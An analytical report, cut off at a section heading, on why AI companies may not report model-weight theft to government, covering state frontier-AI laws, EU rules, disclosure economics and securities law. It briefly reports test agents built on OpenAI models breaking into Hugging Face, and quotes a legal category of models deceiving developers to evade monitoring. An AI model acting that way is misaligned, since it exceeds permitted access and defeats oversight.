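# Why AI companies may not report breaches to government: the business and legal risks

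## What a breach at an AI company is, who can be told, and what must be reported

A breach, or intrusion, is unauthorised access to a company's computer systems, whether or not the intruder takes anything. At an AI company, the most valuable target is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Governments have reason to want to know about such a theft early. In the United States, though, a company that discovers one can often lawfully keep it secret, and telling the government can lose the company money or customers, or lead to a lawsuit.

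The decision about whom to tell begins when the security team finds an intruder, perhaps through an odd login or a large transfer of data at night. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, usually takes charge of it. Outside lawyers who specialise in breaches join within a day or two, as does the insurer, because cyber-insurance policies commonly make prompt notice a condition of payment. Executives think about customers and any fundraising under way, and the board hears about the breach if it looks serious. The security team may want outside help at once, while the lawyers would rather not commit the company to anything until the facts are clear, because early findings about a breach are often wrong.

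A company can report a breach to a government body, usually in confidence, or disclose it to the public, investors or customers. It can do either without the other. Most of the commercial damage comes from disclosure, which is why much of the fear of reporting is that the report will not stay confidential. The statutes do not use the two terms consistently. California's law, for example, has companies "disclose" an incident to the police.

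### What the intruder may have taken

Customer data is subject to the most legal requirements. If the intruder reached names, account details or people's conversations with a chatbot, breach-notification laws may require the company to tell those people, and often a regulator too. Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in to one another, matter mostly because of what they give access to. A stolen key may belong to a customer, who needs to know about the theft to replace it.

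Research secrets are the training methods, unpublished results and design choices that put one laboratory some months ahead of another. Hardly any law requires their owner to tell anyone when they are stolen. Trade-secret law lets the company sue the thief, but it protects only information that the owner took reasonable steps to keep secret. This gives lawyers one more reason to be careful about how they describe a theft. Model weights are the newest category. Legislators in three states and the European Union have written rules that name them, but those rules have less effect than one might expect.

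A single intrusion can affect all of these, and the company may not know which ones for weeks. Logs may record that someone opened a storage system but not what data, if any, they took.

### Who can hear about it

A company can report a breach even when no law requires it to. It can call the FBI, which investigates computer crime and can get court orders to trace the servers an intruder used. It can call the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps victims contain attacks and warns other organisations about the methods used. It can also tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, which tests advanced models and so is well placed to judge what a stolen one could do. CAISI works with companies by agreement and cannot compel a report. State offices in California, New York and Illinois handle reports under new state laws. In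 the EU, a company can contact the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models.

Reporting a breach can help the company. If the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service, federal agencies may already know the group, its tools and its other victims, and may be able to tell the security team where to look next. An early report also looks better afterwards than a late one. But much of the benefit goes to others, such as the rival laboratory that the same group will target next, while the company that reported bears the risks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies are also discouraged from reporting because, as long as it is almost entirely voluntary, those that offer information will draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

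### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same four ways:

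- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

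The clause most relevant to a break-in is the one about weights. In the enacted text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the clause lists access, modification and exfiltration (copying out), followed by a condition of death or injury. A lawyer might try to argue that the condition applies only to exfiltration, but the bill's history makes that argument hard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes the bill's supporters had accepted to meet opposition, and one of them limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same wording for this clause. Theft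 of weights alone is therefore not reportable under any of the three.

Under the version that the New York State Senate first passed, theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them was a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The amended act repealed that article and adopted California's definition.

A theft that costs a company billions does not in itself count as a catastrophic risk that has come about. The definition includes more than $1 billion of damage to property, tangible or intangible, but the damage has to arise from the model itself doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A person copying a file fits none of these.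 California and New York also don't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

The laws differ mainly in their clocks and their recipients.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
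| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and that report goes to the police or another suitable authority. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lists the Illinois penalties, and a summary of the signed law by the technology vendor Carahsoft has the same figures.

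These sums are small for the companies concerned. For a large developer with annual revenue just over $500 million, California's maximum is about 0.2 per cent of that revenue. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

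All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that in California the contents go instead to members of the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. The text of SB 53 allows wider sharing. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and to the developer's own cybersecurity when doing so. A company therefore cannot be sure that its report will stay within the state government. The public gets an anonymised annual summary at most, and California's first is due on 1 January 2027.

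The reports can contain very little detail. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena object that this leaves out most of what an official would need, such as how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether the harm is continuing.

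Arnold and Llerena's larger complaint is that companies may need to investigate an incident to learn whether they must report it, when the point of a report is to start an investigation. They wrote after test agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and they found it unclear whether even that was reportable. The three categories that require actual harm did not apply. Under the remaining one, somebody would have to decide whether the agents had "deceived" OpenAI or had simply used every means available, and whether the episode showed increased catastrophic risk, which they thought was the hardest element to satisfy. They would have companies report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed, and they would give agencies power to write more detailed rules.

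The usual objection to wider reporting duties is that they mean more paperwork for companies in the middle of an emergency. Arnold and Llerena answer that companies could send a bare notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident, with clear rules on confidentiality. That seems right for model weights in particular, because whether an outsider copied a file is a question of fact, unlike whether a model deceived anyone, which is a matter of interpretation. Incomplete logs can still sometimes leave the question of copying open.

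### What the European Union requires

European law comes closer to covering a quiet theft. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example. The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers copying by an unauthorised outsider or by the model itself. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, or suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model led to the breach. The other deadlines are two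 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Signatories must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it, which is far more information than any American state requires.

The code's deadlines still fit weight theft awkwardly. They apply where the "involvement" of a company's model led to the breach, but when someone steals the weights, the model is stolen and is hardly the cause of the breach. Where the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a term, its definition also takes precedence over the code. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption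 of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of weights that nobody has yet used has arguably led to none of these harms.

However, the drafters listed exfiltration by name and gave it a separate deadline from deaths, which would be strange if a theft counted only once someone had died. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a signatory to report, but a company that preferred not to would have grounds to argue that it didn't have to.

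A company that argued with the European Commission would face a regulator new to enforcing these rules. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the American fines. A report to the Commission might also reach other governments. Arnold and Llerena point to a provision of the Act that lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, and they would like the United States to use it.

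### A theft with no victims yet

Suppose a privately held Californian company with several billion dollars in revenue learns in December 2026 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The intruder accessed no personal data, and nobody has been harmed.

Under SB 53 the company does not have to report the theft, because it has caused no death, injury or catastrophe and the model deceived nobody. This is true even if the company has good evidence that the thief wants to use the model to help with a biological weapon. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to critical safety incidents, though it seems written for a case like this. On the plain wording, a theft of weights is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or injury. The same will be true in New York and Illinois from January.

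The company's own promises may impose stricter duties. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If it promises to tell the government about stolen weights, staying silent could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The duty to comply can also discourage reporting, because explaining how the thief got in may show that the company wasn't following the security practices it had described. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable. A company that lawfully kept quiet about a theft may therefore still break the law if it later praises its security.

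Executives also don't fully control whether the government finds out. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a critical safety incident more broadly for these whistleblower protections than for its reporting rules, so that the term also covers thefts of model weights that result in property damage. The broader definition affects which employees the law protects but doesn't expand what the company must report.

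If the company offers the model in Europe and has signed the code of practice, it faces the five-day deadline and the argument over whether the theft counts as a serious incident. Other laws add little here. Breach-notification laws apply only to breaches of personal data. CIRCIA, a federal statute of 2022, will require the critical infrastructure firms it covers to report serious incidents to CISA. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies that share certain threat data but doesn't require anyone to share it. Contracts may require the company to tell a cloud provider or a large customer, but that disclosure need not reach any government.

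But if someone later uses the copied model to hurt people, California's 15-day reporting period would start on the day the company discovers that its stolen weights led to the injury. The company may have no way to find this out, because the copy runs on somebody else's machines.

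## Investor confidence: when silence pays

Concern about investors is one reason a company might not report a breach to the government, although a confidential report affects investors only if the breach then becomes public. The strength of this deterrent therefore depends on how much public disclosure would cost the company and how much a report raises the chance of it. Economists have studied the cost of disclosure for more than twenty years, almost entirely at publicly traded companies.

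### How a company can gain by saying nothing

In the simplest theory, a company gains nothing by staying silent. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a Stanford course, explains why using students' grades. Suppose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. An employer will assume that the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grade. The silent average then drops to 2.45, which leads more students to reveal theirs, and so on until only those with the lowest grades have nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. A company would face the same pressure if investors knew that it had suffered a breach, because they would take its silence to mean the worst.

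Investors usually don't know whether a silent company has found a breach. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold news that would move the share price, and later researchers applied the one based on this uncertainty to breaches. Most companies that say nothing about a breach have not found one, but they can't prove it, so investors can't tell them apart from a company that is hiding one. Investors can only mark down every silent company a little, by the chance that it is hiding a breach multiplied by the average loss that such a company would hide.

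The manager of a breached company compares this markdown with the fall that disclosure would bring. If the breach would cost less than the markdown, disclosing it raises the share price, because investors stop suspecting something worse. If it would cost more, the manager keeps quiet. Small losses come out and large ones stay hidden, with a cut-off between them:

cut-off = chance that a silent company is hiding a breach × average loss from a hidden breach

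Both terms on the right depend on where the cut-off lies, so they have to be solved together. Suppose investors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has found a breach, and that a breach is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to 10 per cent of the company's value. The cut-off then comes out at about 1 per cent. A silent company has an 18 per cent chance of hiding a breach, the hidden breaches cost 5.5 per cent on average, and 18 per cent of 5.5 is about 1. Companies disclose the cheapest tenth of breaches and hide the rest. The more investors suspect at the start, the more they hear:

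| Investors' estimate of the chance of a breach | Largest loss a company discloses | Share of breaches hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% of value | 90% |
| 50% | 2.7% of value | 73% |
| 90% | 6.3% of value | 37% |

Dye wrote about information that changes a company's share price but not its future earnings, whereas disclosing a breach can also reduce earnings by driving customers away or starting lawsuits. Smith's notes cover a separate family of models in which disclosure itself costs money. Adding such a cost makes silence even more attractive. In the 20 per cent example, legal and other costs equal to 1 per cent of the company's value would be enough to stop companies disclosing any breach.

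Dye's model leaves out several things that might make managers more forthcoming. It assumes that managers care only about the current share price and that investors never find out what has been hidden. In practice, as Smith points out, managers release bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or because they fear being sued for delay. Guttman and Kremer (2024) add outside news that may be true or false, which is closer to the position of a company whose attackers are boasting online. In their model, managers always hide the worst news, always reveal the best, and sometimes reveal what falls in between, so there is no single cut-off.

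### Share prices after disclosed and hidden attacks

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) tested whether companies hide the worse attacks. They combined a commercial database of cyber incidents with a larger one that security firms contribute to, and checked the dates against news reports and company filings. This gave them 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. About three quarters of the attacks reached confidential data such as card numbers, medical records or passwords.

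They counted an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. They counted it as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without saying so. The retailer Target, for example, confirmed the theft of 40 million customers' card details three weeks after the breach, when others had already found it. In a third group, outsiders discovered the attack and the company either said it had done no material damage or ignored the news.

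For each attack, Amir and colleagues calculated the return on the company's shares, starting the day before investors learned of the attack, and subtracted the market's return.

| Type of attack | Number | After 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Discovered by outsiders, called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

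Thirty trading days are about six weeks, though the paper calls them a month. Only the falls after withheld attacks are statistically significant. On average, investors hardly reacted when companies announced their own breaches.

Other measures also suggest that withheld attacks were more serious, though the evidence is weaker. On a severity index from 0 to 10, based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Among companies that later gave a figure for the damage, it averaged 1.81 per cent of market value for 13 withheld attacks and 0.62 per cent for 19 disclosed ones. That difference is large, but it could be due to chance because the sample is so small.

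Companies that withheld attacks had fewer stock-market analysts following them than companies that disclosed, about ten on average against fourteen, and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Top executives' own shares and options also seem to have mattered. Companies where these holdings were above the median withheld 33 per cent of attacks, compared with 23 per cent at other companies. *Insider Trading and Disclosure*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, reports that top officers sold shares after attacks that their companies withheld and before investors found out. It reports no unusual selling before attacks that companies disclosed.

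The main comparison has a weakness in its third group. Outsiders discovered 133 of the attacks, and the researchers relied on the companies' own statements to exclude 86 of them as immaterial. Combining these with the 47 withheld attacks gives an average fall of 0.64 per cent over 30 trading days, slightly less than the fall after disclosed attacks. The researchers had good reasons to separate the 86, since securities law doesn't require companies to disclose immaterial attacks, and they were also milder on the severity index, at 3.08. But companies have an obvious motive to call an attack immaterial. Amir and colleagues write in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that immateriality is the most common reason companies give for silence and that the true reason is probably the lawsuits that follow disclosure. The third group also fits Dye's model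 badly, because companies in the model volunteer their small losses, and many in this group did not.

### Where the 40 per cent comes from

Amir and colleagues used the two averages to estimate how strongly investors must suspect a hidden breach before a manager discloses. They needed the cut-off, meaning the largest loss that companies disclose, but could observe only the average disclosed loss. They therefore assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cut-off, which makes the cut-off twice the average, or 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 per cent. They took the 3.56 per cent fall after discovery as the average hidden loss. The cut-off equals the chance of hiding multiplied by the average hidden loss, so the chance is 1.44 / 3.56, or about 40 per cent. The three-day figures give 0.66 / 1.47, or about 45 per cent.

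The 40 per cent figure is an estimate of how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before disclosing one pays, not the share of attacks that companies hide. Few investors suspect an ordinary company that much, so Amir and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure is rare. They did not measure suspicion directly, but derived the figure entirely from the two price falls and the model.

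The 40 per cent estimate changes considerably under different assumptions. If disclosed losses cluster near the cut-off instead of spreading evenly, the cut-off could be as low as 0.72 per cent and the estimate as low as 20 per cent, which the researchers treat as a minimum. Using companies' own damage figures instead of share prices gives 69 per cent. The calculation relies on the 0.72 per cent figure, which is not reliably different from zero, although the researchers report that the 40 per cent estimate is.

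They also give estimates by severity, from 54 per cent for the mildest attacks to 99.7 per cent for the worst, but these appear to contain a mistake. To calculate the price fall for a withheld attack, they add the separate effect they estimated for disclosed attacks, though no attack belongs to both groups. Without that addition, the figure for the worst attacks is about 117 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. The headline 40 per cent does not depend on this step, but the method clearly can't support fine distinctions.

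More generally, the fall after discovery may include a punishment for hiding the attack. Investors may suspect that managers are hiding other things, and may expect lawsuits over the concealment. If so, the 3.56 per cent overstates the damage from the attack itself, and the 40 per cent is too low. Among the 38 companies that published damage figures, withholding was associated with a short-term fall of about 2.3 per cent beyond that explained by the damage, though the evidence for this is weak. The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of concealment by comparing companies incorporated in states with stricter notification rules with those incorporated elsewhere. The penalty disappeared, but one version of the test implied that hiding an attack raises the share price over the following days, which is hard to believe.

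The timing of discovery and disclosure also hints that investors punish concealment. When outsiders discovered an attack more than two weeks after the company had, the shares fell by 4.83 per cent on average, compared with 1.30 per cent when outsiders discovered it sooner. But when companies took at least two weeks and then disclosed the attack themselves, their shares did no worse than those of companies that disclosed promptly. Every group except the prompt disclosures is small, with between 17 and 30 attacks. Still, the results suggest that a company can take time to investigate with little harm to its share price, as long as it discloses the attack before outsiders discover it.

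The data exclude attacks that outsiders never discovered, and nobody knows for certain whether this biases the result up or down. If big attacks are more likely to surface, the hidden ones are milder on average than the sample suggests. The opposite could be true for thefts of secrets. Customers and banks notice the fraud that follows when card numbers are stolen. Copied model weights may be worth far more and produce no such signal, so these thefts could be both costly and absent from the data. Amir and colleagues used industry breach counts to correct for missing attacks and got similar results, but such a correction is of limited use for thefts that are rarely counted.

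### How far share prices fall

Most research on breaches and share prices doesn't separate disclosed attacks from withheld ones. It uses event studies, which estimate how a share price would normally have moved and treat any departure from that estimate around the announcement as the market's response. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) stresses that this method measures what investors expect a breach to cost, which may differ from the actual cost.

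Recent event studies mostly find small, short-lived falls in share prices after news of a cyber-attack. In the largest of them, *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) examined 776 news reports of attacks on listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by 0.15 per cent on the day and 0.30 per cent over three days, but over eleven days or more the fall was not statistically significant. The companies were worth $206 billion on average, so a 0.30 per cent fall came to about $619 million. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun (2021) examined 58 breaches, each the first that a company had publicly disclosed, and found a significant fall only on the day after the announcement. In the years that followed, companies changed their research spending, dividends and chief executives' pay, but their performance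 did not measurably suffer.

Even these small falls may be less certain than they look. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found average falls of between 0.7 and 0.9 per cent over three days, similar to earlier estimates. But the average fall was not statistically significant after they allowed for two effects. Breached companies tend to be similar, so their shares move together, and prices swing more widely around such events. Data breaches stood out, with a fall of about 1.3 per cent. The average loss in those cases was $1.9 billion but the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total.

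Some results are much worse for companies. Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents publicly under a dedicated heading, Item 1.05. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, analysed 54 of these disclosures and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07 per cent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent, while shares in larger ones rose by 0.43 per cent.

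Block's figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for market movements, and the 54 filings are a small and unusual sample. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identified 309 filings about cyber incidents, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies made about two thirds of such disclosures under other headings. Companies that chose Item 1.05 were conceding that the incident mattered to investors, so larger falls in their share prices are unsurprising.

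Clare and Coggeshall (2026), in *Discerning Cyber Risk*, dispute the idea that the damage passes quickly. They found that companies reporting significant incidents lagged the market by almost 4.9 per cent after 250 trading days, or about a year. According to The D&O Diary, the study covered 176 events from 2022 to 2024 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. But much else happens to a company in a year, and breached companies may differ from the rest of the index in ways unrelated to the breach. Clare and Coggeshall work for ISS businesses that deal in cyber risk, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

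Company accounts give some support to the view that share prices miss part of the cost. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, compared 338 attacked companies with similar ones that had not been attacked. Two quarters after the incident, the attacked companies' liabilities and their selling and administrative expenses were each about 7 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Profits suffered mainly after ransomware attacks, which stop a business from operating. After data breaches, companies borrowed and invested more but largely kept their profits. A quiet theft of model weights does not interrupt operations, so its effect on profits would probably be closer to that of a data breach, although the main damage, from a competitor having the same model, might take years to appear in the accounts.

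Companies may also keep the measured falls small by choosing when to announce a breach. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) estimate that the median breached company lost $347 million in market value on a day with an average amount of other news, but $85 million on a much busier news day. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali likewise found a three-day fall of 0.41 per cent when national or global media carried the story and almost none when only minor outlets did.

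### Whether the fear exceeds the cost

Executives at large listed companies are probably wrong to expect investors to punish them severely for disclosing an ordinary breach. The share price typically falls by less than 1 per cent, which is often too little to distinguish from its normal movements. But these averages come mainly from breaches that became public, and if Dye is right, companies volunteered the milder ones, so the averages offer little reassurance to a manager with a serious breach. Executives also remember extreme cases such as Equifax, a credit-reporting company whose share price fell by more than 30 per cent after it disclosed a huge theft of personal data in 2017.

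The figures from Amir and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a serious attack. If disclosing it would cost about 1.8 per cent of the company's value (the average damage that companies reported for withheld attacks) and discovery by outsiders would cost 3.56 per cent, silence has the lower expected cost when the chance of discovery is below about one half. This holds only for a manager who considers just the next few weeks of share prices, and the 1.8 per cent comes from only 13 companies. Still, the calculation shows why a heavier penalty for concealment may not persuade companies to disclose attacks when discovery is unlikely.

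A confidential report to government costs a company much less than public disclosure. Suppose that reporting raises the chance of the breach becoming public by five percentage points, and that publicity would cost the company 3.56 per cent of its value. The expected cost of reporting is then about 0.18 per cent of its value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $178 million, with little direct benefit to offset it, but it is a twentieth of what executives might expect if they equate reporting with public disclosure. This estimate depends on how well the government keeps secrets, which event studies don't measure.

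### When the shares have no daily price

Privately held companies have no daily share price. Investors set a value only when the company raises money, lets employees sell shares, lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer. Between these occasions, disclosing a breach has no immediate effect on that value, so the incentive to hide one should grow as the next occasion approaches.

Private investors are fewer than public shareholders and can know much more. They may sit on the board, and before investing they can ask whether anyone has broken into the company's systems. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1999) models the sale of a company by sealed bids, in which some bidders may learn whether the managers are withholding information. The more likely bidders are to know this, the worse the news that managers are willing to disclose, because silence fools fewer people.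 A direct question has a similar effect, because investors are likely to take a refusal to answer as a sign of a breach.

However, an honest company doesn't always get a higher price when investors are better informed. In Dye's model, the expected sale price at first falls as bidders become more likely to be informed, and rises only once most of them are. It falls because of what economists call the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who knew least, so cautious bidders lower their offers. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* describes a related trade-off for companies listing their shares. Disclosure reassures investors who fear that others know more than they do, but holding back bad news can raise the expected price.

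The thin trade in private shares could make disclosure more or less likely. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that easier trading makes disclosure more likely when disclosure is costly and everyone knows that the manager has information. When investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, as with a secret breach, easier trading can make disclosure less likely, so managers of companies whose shares rarely trade might disclose more. But private companies also lack stock-market analysts, whose attention was associated with disclosure in the study by Amir and colleagues, and they often pay their executives largely in shares, which was associated with silence.

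Suppose a company valued at $100 billion is raising $10 billion, and news of a breach lowers its valuation by 3.56 per cent, the fall that followed discovered attacks. The new investors would get about 9.4 per cent of the company instead of 9.1 per cent, a difference the founders would hardly notice. They have more reason to fear that the main investor will delay or withdraw and others will follow, or that a buyer will renegotiate the price, as Verizon did when it bought Yahoo's internet business. Event studies can't measure that risk, because they need a share that trades every day and a public announcement with a known date.

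A company that discovers a breach a few weeks before a funding round has a strong reason to delay reporting it until the money arrives. But the new investors will then have paid a price that did not reflect the breach, and they may have grounds to sue.

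## Funding rounds, share sales and securities law

Investors who bought shares without hearing about a breach may have two claims, one under the contract they signed and one for securities fraud. Both depend on what the company knew on the day of the sale and what it told the buyers. Reporting the breach to the government produces a dated official record of what the company knew, though it doesn't create either claim.

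### What investors ask before they pay

Before a large funding round, the investors' lawyers carry out due diligence, an examination of the company's finances, contracts and legal problems. They usually ask for a list of recent security incidents, and the company answers in writing or puts documents in a password-protected data room. A company that lists a breach this way discloses it only to a few people who have promised to keep it confidential, so the government may still not know about it.

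In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers from Uber, then privately held, and the company kept the breach quiet for a year. In late 2017 its new management told SoftBank, a Japanese group negotiating to buy a stake, a few weeks before telling regulators and the public. SoftBank and its partners still invested, buying most of their shares at a valuation of about $48 billion, some 30 per cent below the previous one. Uber had many other troubles that year, so the breach may explain little of the discount.

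In the share purchase agreement, the company repeats some of its answers as representations, which are statements of fact that investors can sue over if they prove untrue. Many American start-ups adapt a model agreement published by the National Venture Capital Association. The data clause in that agreement covers personal information, so a company that has had only its model weights stolen could sign it truthfully. Investors in an AI company have good reason to ask for a broader statement, such as that no outsider has gained access to source code or weights. The company lists any exceptions in a disclosure schedule attached to the agreement. It usually repeats its representations at closing, when the money changes hands, so if it finds an intruder after signing but before closing, it has to amend the schedule or repeat a statement it knows is false.

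An investor suing under the contract does not have to prove that anyone lied. Companies therefore try to limit their representations to what they know, and the outcome of a case can then depend on when they discovered the breach.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

The main American rule against securities fraud, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, applies to the sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million. An investor who sues under the rule must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly (scienter), and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

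Suppose a company knows that someone has stolen a copy of its best model's weights. Telling investors that nobody has ever taken its weights would be a false statement. Telling them that a theft could harm the business one day would be a half-truth, because they would assume that none has happened yet. Not mentioning the subject at all would be pure silence.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and its filings had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. When it later revealed that customers were giving up storage, its shares fell by about 41 per cent. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the limit. The Court held that failing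 to disclose required information supports a claim under that part of Rule 10b-5 only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

The ruling protects a private company less than it seems to. Buyers in a negotiated sale ask about breaches, and an answer that conceals one is either a lie or a half-truth. The Court did not decide whether silence can violate the other parts of the rule, which prohibit fraudulent schemes. Insiders who hold material secret information must also disclose it before trading, and courts have applied this duty to companies that buy back their own shares.

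A company usually tells a half-truth about a breach by warning investors that one could happen when it already has. In 2024 the IT company Unisys paid the SEC $4 million for describing its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had broken in twice. The same year Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to pay shareholders $350 million over its statements to investors. It had found a software flaw that exposed Google+ data, then said in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators' interest.

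### Shares sold by employees

Private companies often let their staff sell shares through a tender offer, in which outside investors buy at a fixed price. SEC rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and a company could discover a breach during that time. The buyers can then claim that the company should have told them before they paid. A company that grants its staff more than $10 million of shares in a year also generally has to give them financial statements and a description of the risks, which can mislead them by leaving out a breach.

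Employees who know about a material breach can't lawfully sell their shares until the buyers know too. In 2017 Jun Ying, a technology executive at Equifax, worked out that the company had suffered a large breach. He exercised his share options and sold the shares for nearly $1 million before Equifax announced the breach. He avoided a loss of about $117,000 and went to prison for four months. A company can prevent such sales by stopping everyone from trading, but employees who have waited a year for a chance to sell will guess that something is wrong.

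A stock-market listing makes the timing still more awkward. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). If the company had found a serious intrusion that week, it would have had to establish very quickly whether the breach was material and who already knew about it.

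### Comparing the report with the sales pitch

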